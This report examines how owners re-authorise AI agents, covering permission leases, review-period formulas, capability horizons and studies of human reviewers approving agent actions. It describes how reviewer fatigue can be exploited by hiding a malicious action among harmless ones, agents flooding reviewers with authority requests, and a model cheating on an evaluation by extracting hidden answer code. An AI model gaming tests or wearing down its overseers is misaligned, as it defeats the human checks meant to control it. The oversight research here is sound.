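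Each change in permissions produces a new version number. The system attaches the current number to each approval it issues, and the enforcement point rejects the approval if that number is out of date. Shajari tried this with a trading agent and a simulated broker.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| An untested model replaces the tested one | permissions narrow |
| The market moves outside the tested conditions | the largest order falls from $10,000 to $1,000, and live trading stops |
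| The market returns to normal | the earlier permissions return |
| Someone changes the dashboard's colours | no effect |
| The agent uses an approval from before the narrowing | the gateway rejects it, and nothing reaches the broker |

Under a more tolerant policy, the agent could still place live orders of up to $5,000 after the same market change. Evidence alone therefore does not determine how much authority an agent gets, because someone has to choose the policy.

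These software tests use one invented setting and confirm that the program follows its rules. The setup already listed which evidence depended on the model and which on the market, so the tests don't show that the system would discover an unlisted dependency. They also stop at the gateway, so they don't cover an order already on its way to a real broker when permissions change.

Shajari describes three options for an agent that has learned or changed its own software. The owner can reduce important permissions until new tests are complete, keep only the permissions whose supporting evidence still applies, or keep them all if the earlier tests explicitly covered this kind of change. The prototype did not test learning. After a switch to a new model, the maintenance agent might keep its reading budget while its cloud operations wait for the engineer.

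### Does automatic reissue count?

AgentBound, the system that produces signed receipts, uses two levels of permission for agents that run on a schedule. The owner signs a "standing delegation" that names the agent, its maximum scope, how often it runs and a fixed end date. At the start of each cycle, the software uses this delegation to issue a short-lived credential for one task, tied to the latest version of the owner's rules. The delegation cannot authorise any action directly.

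One advantage is that a stolen task credential soon stops working. Another is that if the owner tightens a rule on Monday, the agent follows it in Tuesday's cycle. Kaul and colleagues say a benefit is that such changes reach the agent without manual re-authorisation. They have published no empirical results for the system.

Reissuing credentials this way does not re-authorise the agent, because nobody decides whether it should continue. If the engineer delegated authority for two weeks and the maintenance agent received a new credential each day, it would receive fourteen credentials based on one decision she made at the start. If she left the company on the second day, the agent would still receive the remaining credentials. The relevant review period is therefore two weeks, however long each credential lasts.

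An automatic step could count as re-authorisation if, like a reviewer, it examined what the agent did in the last cycle, used evidence the agent does not control, and could refuse. Shajari's system comes closer, since it can withdraw permissions when evidence stops applying. But it also restored the trading agent's larger limit without new approval. That is reasonable if the owner approved this exact response in advance, but it doesn't show whether the owner still wants the agent to trade at all.

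### The last mandate a business approved

Wee, an independent researcher in AI governance, makes a legal argument for returning to the owner's own decision. In Wee's example, an agent may place orders of up to £50,000 with approved suppliers, and it checks a live register before each order. A later update, which passes technical review, makes the agent faster by using the approval status stored when each supplier joined instead of checking the register. Months later, the company removes a supplier that has failed its checks. The agent's account, credentials and spending limit have not changed, and it sends that supplier a £40,000 order.

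The technical reviewers asked whether the update was fit to release, usually by comparing it with the previous version. Small changes can each pass that comparison yet together move the agent far from the version the business approved. Wee therefore argues that an agent's authority should stay tied to the last mandate the business expressly approved. A written record would set out the purpose, limits, safeguards, system version and person responsible, and list the changes that may go ahead without a new decision. A security patch could proceed, but removing the live supplier check would need a new decision from the mandate's owner before release.

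The argument draws on agency law, which governs people who act for others. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of that law, an agent's actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent, even if nobody has revoked it.

Wee acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott treats AI systems as instruments rather than legal agents, so the rule does not apply to them directly. The rule also depends on an agent who can recognise that consent has probably ended. Software may not be able to, so the business has to assign that judgement to a person and make sure they learn of relevant changes.

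A business may still be bound by its agent's orders after it ends the agent's authority internally. A supplier who still sees the same account and ordering channel can reasonably believe that the agent may buy, and both American and English law can protect that belief. Wee recommends that a business agree with its important suppliers on how it will announce a narrower mandate. So if the engineer ends the maintenance agent's permission to place orders, she should block its purchases at the enforcement point and tell any supplier that has been accepting its orders.

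## Choosing the length of the re-authorisation period

The three-day period in the maintenance agent's lease was a guess. A longer period would mean fewer reviews for the engineer but could let a mistake continue for longer. Maintenance engineers face the same choice with equipment whose faults only an inspection reveals. Their simplest formula also works for agents if the owner can estimate what a review costs, how often faults arise and how much damage a fault does while it lasts.

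### The basic formula

Suppose a review costs c, faults arise at an average rate of λ per hour, and each fault does d of damage per hour until the next review ends it. With a review every T hours, reviewing costs c/T per hour. A fault can begin at any moment between two reviews, so on average it lasts half the period, T/2. The total is

cost per hour = c/T + λdT/2

A short period makes the first part large, and a long period makes the second part large. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + λd/2, equals zero:

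T* = √(2c/(λd))

If a review costs $30, a fault arises once every 100 hours (λ = 0.01) and each fault costs $200 an hour, the best period is √(60/2), or about 5.5 hours. Reviews and faults then cost about $5.50 an hour each. A three-day period would cost about $72 an hour, nearly all of it from undetected faults.

These values are hypothetical, but the formula works with rough estimates. Because it takes a square root, a fourfold error in the fault rate only doubles or halves the period. A period twice or half as long as the best one costs 25% more.

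*Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) uses a fuller version for machinery. It adds the cost of replacing parts, calculates the expected downtime from the parts' failure statistics, and recalculates the interval after each inspection to allow for the parts' age. An agent's owner can also recalculate the period at each renewal, using new evidence about how often the agent goes wrong.

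The formula needs one correction for agents, because a longer record takes longer to read. Suppose a review costs a fixed amount plus an amount for every hour of work it covers. The per-hour amount is the same however long the period is, so only the fixed amount belongs in the formula. If $10 of the $30 is fixed, the best period falls from 5.5 hours to 3.2.

### When the reviewer misses faults

So far, every review has ended every fault. Suppose instead that a reviewer catches each fault with probability q. The fault lasts T/2 on average until the first review, and one more full period for every review that misses it. Since it takes 1/q reviews on average to catch a fault, the fault lasts T(1/q − 1/2), and the best period becomes

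T* = √(c/(λd(1/q − 1/2)))

When q is 1, this reduces to the basic formula. When q is 0.136, a low rate for which the next section gives evidence, the best period in the example falls from 5.5 hours to about 1.5 hours. Even with this shorter period, a fault lasts ten hours on average, and the total cost rises from $11 an hour to $41.

A review every hour and a half means 16 a day, and a person doing that many may well do each one less carefully. The formula uses a fixed catch rate, q, so it leaves out this effect. If an owner measures a low catch rate and uses the formula to shorten the period, the catch rate could fall further, and faults could last longer despite the extra reviews.

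Suppose the engineer reviews once a day and catches 80% of faults at each review. A fault then lasts 18 hours on average. If she switches to two reviews a day and her catch rate drops to 50%, the average is still 18 hours. If the rate drops below 50%, faults last longer than they did with one daily review.

In an extreme case, the catch rate is proportional to the period, so halving the time between reviews halves the chance that each review catches a fault. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of faults at 1.5-hour intervals would then catch all of them at 11-hour intervals, and the total cost would fall from $41 an hour to about $14. Real reviewers probably fall between this case and a fixed catch rate. Before shortening a period, an owner therefore needs to know how the catch rate changes with the period, which she can't learn from a single measurement.

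The formula also treats each review as a fresh chance to catch the same fault, which overestimates the chance of detection if the fault doesn't appear on the review sheet. Anyone watching the green dashboard in the story of the $47,000 loop would have missed the problem as easily at the tenth review as at the first. More frequent reviews don't help with such faults, but a better sheet, a second reviewer or a fixed end date for the whole job might.

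### Damage that no review can prevent

Some harm is complete as soon as the agent acts. If such actions happen μ times an hour and each causes a loss of H, they add μH to the hourly cost. This term does not depend on the period T, so it does not affect the best choice of T. A deleted backup is just as lost whether the next review is in an hour or in three days. A review can stop the agent from deleting another backup, but only a budget or a ceiling can limit the first loss.

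The budget also affects the best period because it limits how fast damage can build up. If damage per hour is proportional to the budget, cutting the budget to a quarter doubles the best period. An owner who is short of reviewers can therefore tighten the budget and review less often.

### A model that places checks to save time

The basic formula spaces reviews evenly. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, CHI 2026) presents a model that can space them unevenly. The researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents, most of which ask for confirmation only when the task is finished. Seven disliked being asked only at the end. When the result was wrong, they typically went back to the start, looked for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything after that.

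The model needs the probability that the agent gets each step right, along with the time it takes to confirm a result, inspect a single step and redo a step. If the user last confirmed step i, the chance that the first error is at step m is

pᵢ₊₁ × pᵢ₊₂ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ)

For each possible next checkpoint, the model uses these probabilities to calculate the total expected time for confirming, finding the error, and redoing the work. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest total. Checkpoints tend to be closer together around steps where the agent is unreliable.

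Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and most runs contained an error modelled on a real agent's failure. With the model's checkpoints, participants finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

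Participants finished about 29% sooner when the error came early and 2% sooner when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late. Each check took 38% less time than a check at the end because there was less to read. This supports separating the time a review takes into a fixed part and a part that grows with the amount of work.

The model minimises completion time and does not measure harm. A wrong item in a cart and a payment to the wrong person count the same if both take 20 seconds to redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and leave mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work. The model also assumes that users who check a wrong result recognise that it is wrong, but participants in the first study failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. Participants were sitting at a screen for a four-minute task, so the results are better evidence on how to divide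 up a short task than on how long an agent may work unseen.

### Can a task horizon set the period?

An owner with no estimate of λ might look for one in tests of how long agents work before they fail. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) schedules each inspection of deteriorating equipment so that the chance of failure before it stays below a limit, Q. If failures come at a constant rate, the period is

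T = −ln(1 − Q)/λ

With one failure in 100 hours and a limit of 5%, this gives a period of 5.1 hours. The method needs no estimate of damage or review costs, so it gives the same period for a failed lookup and a failed payment unless the owner chooses a different limit for each.

The best-known tests come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it is expected to complete with a given reliability. Length is measured as the time a human expert would need. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers longer measurements unreliable with these tasks.

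Nobody would give an agent authority over servers on the strength of a 50% success rate, so the owner has to work out the horizon for a higher one. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per hour of human work. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have a half-life of 16 hours, like a radioactive substance:

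chance of success on a task of t hours = 2^(−t/16)

This gives 80% success on tasks of 5.2 hours and 99% on tasks of 14 minutes. But the measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which takes the number from Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced these horizons, also found a gap like this. Its 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts about three times.

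Other curves can fit both numbers. METR uses a log-logistic curve, and other researchers have used a Weibull curve. The table extends all three to higher reliabilities.

| Curve | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 16 hours | 5.2 hours | 71 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Log-logistic, 1/(1 + (t/16)^0.84) | 16 hours | 3.1 hours | 29 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Weibull, 2^(−(t/16)^0.69) | 16 hours | 3.1 hours | 22 minutes | 2 minutes |

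The last two curves agree at 50% and 80% reliability, but at 99% one gives a horizon twice as long as the other. Even a 95% horizon could not be measured confidently in the 2025 paper, so the data can't settle which curve is right. If an owner wants 99% reliability, the length of the period would therefore depend mainly on which curve they chose.

The 50% horizon is uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that results are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models approach the limit of the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

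### Does an agent become safer as it works?

Whether later reviews can be further apart seems to depend partly on how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Ord has since withdrawn the half-life hypothesis and concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. If so, an agent that has worked well for ten hours would need less watching in the eleventh.

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these curves cannot support that conclusion, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. At first the average failure rate is 0.35 per hour. After five hours nearly all the hard tasks have failed, and the average rate among the remaining tasks is about 0.03 per hour. The average has fallen by more than 90%, even though the failure rate of each task has stayed the same.

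For the maintenance agent, the difference matters when it changes tasks. Ten hours of successful library updates may show that library updates are easy for this agent, but they give little evidence of how it will handle the database move it starts in the eleventh hour. If the agent itself became more reliable as it worked, those ten hours would also be evidence that it will handle the move well.

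Zhao proposes running each task more than once to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed should equal the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long, because the total risk of failure is the same. In METR's older set of tasks, five frontier models succeeded on both runs more often than they succeeded once on tasks of double the length, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. Results on the newer set depend on how METR obtained the human times. The finding also rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and Zhao notes that tasks whose difficulty doesn't match their human time could produce the same pattern.

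*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a failure rate that accelerates over long runs. It recommends that companies measure reliability on their own tasks and plan for less reliability than they measure. The evidence conflicts, but there is no good reason to lengthen the interval between reviews just because an agent has been running for a long time.

### Newer horizons and real work

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It adds that no model met the standard on work that requires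 judgement. If a working week is 40 hours and is the task length at which models succeed half the time, a constant failure rate would imply 80% success on 13-hour tasks and 99% success on 35-minute tasks.

Horizons on real work appear much shorter. OpenAI reported that its coding agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those taking four to eight, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If agents fail at a constant rate, those results imply a 50% horizon of roughly three to four hours. Naam argues from data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong and leave out the messiness of real jobs. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models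 improved, so its numbers do not isolate the models' ability either.

Even an accurate horizon would need converting before it could be used to set the length of a lease, because it measures human working time and a lease is measured in elapsed time. If the maintenance agent works four times as fast as a person, it does 3.1 hours of human work in about 47 minutes.

A horizon also measures task failure rather than harm. An agent that gives up on a test repair has failed but may have done no damage, while one that stops the sales team's demonstration to complete a server clean-up may count as a success. A half-life of 16 hours means 0.043 failures an hour, about four times the fault rate in the $30 example. For an agent working at human speed, the two rates would match if about one failure in four caused lasting damage, but METR does not measure that share. The owner's incident records are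 a better source for λ, even if they are short.

### Fixed periods and periods that depend on power

The simplest choice is a fixed schedule, such as every Monday and Thursday. The reviewer can plan for each re-authorisation, and the agent can't postpone it. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance* argues that fixed intervals cause unnecessary and expensive inspections. But for a single component, *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that inspecting at regular intervals, or whenever the probability of failure reaches a fixed threshold, performs about as well as schedules from much more complex optimisation. Those results concern structures whose deterioration is well studied, but they are still a reason not to build an elaborate scheduler for an agent whose fault rate is a guess.

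Another option is to give more powerful permissions shorter periods. Parkinson and colleagues cap each lease at L/w, where w is the permission's weight. The basic formula would shorten the periods less, because damage appears under a square root.

| Damage per hour, relative to reading | Lease under L/w | Lease under the basic formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
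| 9 | 7 minutes | 20 minutes |

The basic formula minimises the combined cost of reviews and faults. Dividing by weight instead keeps weight multiplied by time the same for every permission, so no lease exposes the owner to more risk than another. An owner who could not absorb one large loss may prefer this stricter rule even though it costs more on average. The comparison also assumes that the weights represent damage, but Parkinson and colleagues say that theirs do not estimate loss. Their leases can be short because the issuer renews them automatically within the budget. A person who had to renew an administrative permission every seven minutes would have little time for other work.

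### Periods that lengthen with a good record

The third option is to review an agent less often as it proves reliable. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research, recommends this approach to human oversight (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It advises developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing its autonomy in advance. It also recommends matching oversight to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. It does not specify how much evidence is enough to relax approval requirements.

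The basic formula suggests that periods should grow slowly. Suppose the engineer first estimates one fault in 100 hours and weights that estimate as 100 hours of observation. After another 300 hours without a fault, she would estimate one fault in 400 hours, and the best period would double from 5.5 hours to 11. Those 300 hours are twelve and a half days, nearly the length of the maintenance agent's job. By contrast, a rule that doubled the period after every clean review would reach 44 hours after the third review.

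A good record in one kind of work is also weak evidence of how an agent will perform in another. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models, so their success at monitoring would not have justified reviewing their coding less often. Each tool category should therefore have its own record, and a new model or a new kind of task should start a new one.

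Rare harm is harder still to rule out, because an agent gets few chances to show that it avoids such harm. If an agent deletes one server a day for ten days without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would need 299 deletions in a row without a mistake, which would take about ten months at one a day. Thousands of harmless reads in the meantime would add nothing to the evidence on deletions.

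The record is also only as reliable as the reviews behind it. If each of ten periods contained a new fault, and the reviewer had a single 13.6% chance of catching each one, there would be a 23% chance that she missed all ten and recorded a perfect history. Lengthening the period because of that record would give her even fewer chances to find the faults.

Periods can reasonably be longer for frequent, reversible work, where mistakes get noticed and the record grows quickly. A good record should not lengthen the period for rare and irreversible actions, because the evidence accumulates too slowly and even the first failure may do serious harm.

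### Setting the maintenance agent's periods

The engineer can now calculate a period for each category. The values below are hypothetical, and the review cost includes only the fixed part. They also assume that the budgets and ceilings described earlier remain in force, which keeps the hourly damage low.

| Category | Fixed cost of a review | Faults | Damage per hour | Formula | Period chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
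| Reading | $10 | 1 in 1,000 hours | $2 | 100 hours | Monday and Thursday |
| Code changes | $20 | 1 in 200 hours | $4 | 45 hours | Monday and Thursday |
| Outgoing messages | $15 | 1 in 500 hours | $10 | 39 hours | one day |
| Cloud operations | $20 | 1 in 500 hours | $50 | 20 hours | one day |

Faults are most frequent in code changes, but they do little damage per hour because a colleague reviews each pull request before merging it. Mistaken cloud operations are rarer, but people can't work while a server they need is down. Reading has the longest re-authorisation period because the session that reads outside text has no way to send data out.

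Four schedules would be hard to keep to, so the engineer uses two. Rounding to these schedules raises the expected cost by about 12% or less for three of the four categories. For code changes, it adds about 12% when the period lasts three days and 30% when it spans a weekend and lasts four. She accepts the increase to avoid a lease that expires on a Sunday, as the second of her three-day leases did.

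The daily leases start at noon on working days. Friday's lease ends on Saturday, and after that the agent cannot send messages or change servers until she renews the lease on Monday. She has nine reviews to do over the two weeks, and three of them cover all four categories.

A daily lease limits the agent to one permanent deletion before each review, compared with three under the old lease. If she could not accept losing even one server, a shorter lease would not help, and she would have to put deletion under the ceiling.

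The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. If she caught only half of them, the best period for cloud operations would fall from 20 hours to about 12. She still reviews once a day, because she would have to fit a second review around her other work and doesn't know how much attention she would give it. After two weeks without a fault, she might review code changes only once a week if the agent takes on a similar job. She would still review cloud operations daily, because the agent could have made at most ten deletions by then.

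## How well people review renewals and how many they can handle

The engineer's schedule assumes that she catches every fault at every review. No published study appears to have measured how well people review periodic renewals, so the evidence comes from similar tasks. In experiments, people who approve agents' actions one at a time miss many dangerous ones, and they seem to get worse as requests accumulate.

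### One dangerous command in a coding session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment, for which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

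The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Anthropic compared them with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a language model that checks tool calls before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands (937), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two human rates come from different people and don't measure how quickly any one person tires. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

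Anthropic sells the product that did well in this study, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The codebase was artificial, so the testers would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed, and they may have been less careful than they are with their own work. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this experiment, even though a reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%.

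### Is a renewal more like a prompt or a plan?

Anthropic reports that, in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. A renewal may be a real decision if people review it as they review plans, but most renewals will go through unread if people treat them like permission prompts.

Neither number measures how well people judge, though. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, without noticing any danger.

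Plans can also mislead the people who review them. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with agents that planned everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and then carried them out in a simulation. Taking part in the planning and execution let users fix some errors but did not help them judge when to trust the outcome. The researchers suggest that people trusted plausible plans even when the plans were wrong. In some tasks, users' changes made the plan worse.

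A renewal resembles a plan review because it is infrequent, covers several decisions at once and invites the reviewer to change the terms. But it also resembles a prompt because it arrives repeatedly in the same form, usually contains nothing wrong and holds up the agent's work until somebody agrees. The maintenance agent's one renewal a day is probably closer to a plan review, but an engineer with eighty a day would probably start treating them as prompts.

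The closest evidence on renewals comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Many of these requests looked harmless in isolation. In one example, an agent requested permission to send a file to an approved auditor, but it had built the file from data the user had said not to share. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different amount of information.

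| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant history joined to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

This supports showing reviewers what the agent has already done at renewal, although the better decisions took about twice as long as those based on a short description. The joined history's advantage over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

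Even volunteers who saw the shortest description refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. One possible reason is that half the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers reason to stay alert. Real reviewers see problems far less often, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk in those conditions.

Current practice also provides little evidence about renewals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems that ask for approval while an agent runs. Most ask about single commands or calls, and a few let people review a plan or review work at a checkpoint. The 17 participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, and the study leaves longer-running work to future research.

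### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each extra request makes a reviewer less careful, sending her more requests could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many requests she has already seen:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Her catch rate then falls to 50% by the 50th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

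Turan applied this formula to 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Software gave each action a risk score, sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer, and let the rest run. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one sends the reviewer so many actions that she is already fatigued when some of the dangerous ones arrive.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
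|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a model, not from tests with human reviewers. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve, and the finding that full review is worse than partial review follows from that choice. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early on. The formula counts requests without any allowance for rest, so it cannot be used to estimate how long a break the reviewer needs.

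The same model shows how an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, fifty harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent only 26%, the attacker needed about a hundred harmless actions before the chance rose above zero. An agent that can request extra authority at any time could tire its reviewer in the same way, so those requests need their own limit.

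### When users write the rules themselves

Standing rules should reduce this load by settling decisions before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

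One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five of the actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

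| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but did not reliably save time in so short a session. All three groups completed most of the required actions.

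The rules protected people so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decisions back to them as prompts. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every action in the private-information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate, yet 23 of 35 users chose "ask". That choice is understandable, because they couldn't know what requests were coming.

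The experiment had no real consequences and took about 11 minutes. Its four broad categories may have pushed people towards "ask", since one rule had to cover both wanted and unwanted purchases. Yan added people to the rules group after the original random assignment, but the original sample gave a similar result.

This is a reason to avoid "ask me each time" as an answer on the renewal form for an authority budget. A limit of five cloud points a day and a ceiling on production systems settle cases in advance. The second group's results also show that a filter can send every case that matters to people and still protect poorly. The model sent them all seven cases of overreach, and they approved 46% of them.

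### How much reviewing twenty agents need

An owner can estimate the time that renewals take before deciding how many agents to run:

review minutes per hour = agents × categories × minutes per review ÷ period in hours

If twenty agents each have four categories to renew every eight hours, and each review takes five minutes, reviewing takes 20 × 4 × 5 ÷ 8 = 50 minutes of every hour. If one eight-minute review covers all four of an agent's categories, this falls to 20 × 8 ÷ 8 = 20 minutes.

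Combining the reviews saves so much time because separate reviews repeat some of the same work. Suppose the reviewer takes four minutes to open an agent's record and recall its job, and one minute to judge each category. Reviewing four categories separately then takes 20 minutes, while reviewing them together takes eight.

Because the agents also work at night, twenty minutes of review an hour adds up to eight hours a day, one person's entire working day. Separate reviews would take 20 hours a day. The company would need reviewers on several shifts, or leases that lapse overnight. It should also stagger the renewals, because if all twenty leases expired at 9:00, the last agent would wait more than two and a half hours for its review.

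The engineer's own schedule is much lighter. At the same rates, her nine reviews of the maintenance agent take about an hour over the two weeks. Twenty agents like it would take her 20 hours, or two hours every working day.

These estimates leave out the time it takes to investigate a problem. If one review in ten needs another 30 minutes, the average combined review takes 11 minutes instead of eight, and the load for twenty agents rises from 20 to 27.5 minutes an hour. With eight-hour leases and eight-minute reviews, a reviewer who has ten minutes an hour to spare can handle at most ten agents, and fewer if any reviews need investigation.

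### Reducing the load without losing the check

Combined reviews clearly save time, but whether people make better decisions in them is unknown. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing it as a batch, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. The results from Hossain and colleagues are consistent with this, except when a violation depended on several linked steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the joined history or the plain log. A single "renew all" button could also lead reviewers to make all four decisions at once out of habit, so the form should require a separate answer for each category.

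A company could measure how many faults a reviewer catches by occasionally planting a fault in a review sheet and recording whether the reviewer finds it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what they catch when they have plenty of time. This would also show an owner how the catch rate changes with the length of the re-authorisation period. Approving a planted case must not give the agent any real authority.

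Reviewers can't reliably judge how well they are doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found many more defects on some than on others.

Estimating a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many test cases. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 planted faults has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The maintenance agent has only nine reviews, so the company would have to pool results across agents and months. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance.

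Limiting each reviewer's load is one way to address fatigue. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum for each level of risk and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how often reviewers disagree. When the load exceeds the limit, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues do not say how high the limit should be, and they report no trial. The drop after 50 prompts in Anthropic's study is a reason to set it well below that number. But a limit can only reduce fatigue, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start.

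Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and a rule that nobody reviews an agent whose output benefits them. The engineer breaks the last rule because she wants the old servers gone. Her deputy could do some of the reviews, but the two of them may apply different standards. When Turan had a language model imitate different reviewers, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45.

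If software automatically renewed the low-risk categories of reading and code changes for all twenty agents, the reviewer's load would fall only from 20 to 15 minutes an hour. Each remaining review would still take six minutes, because the reviewer would have to open the record and recall the job. If ten of the twenty agents did only low-risk work and software renewed them entirely, the load would halve.

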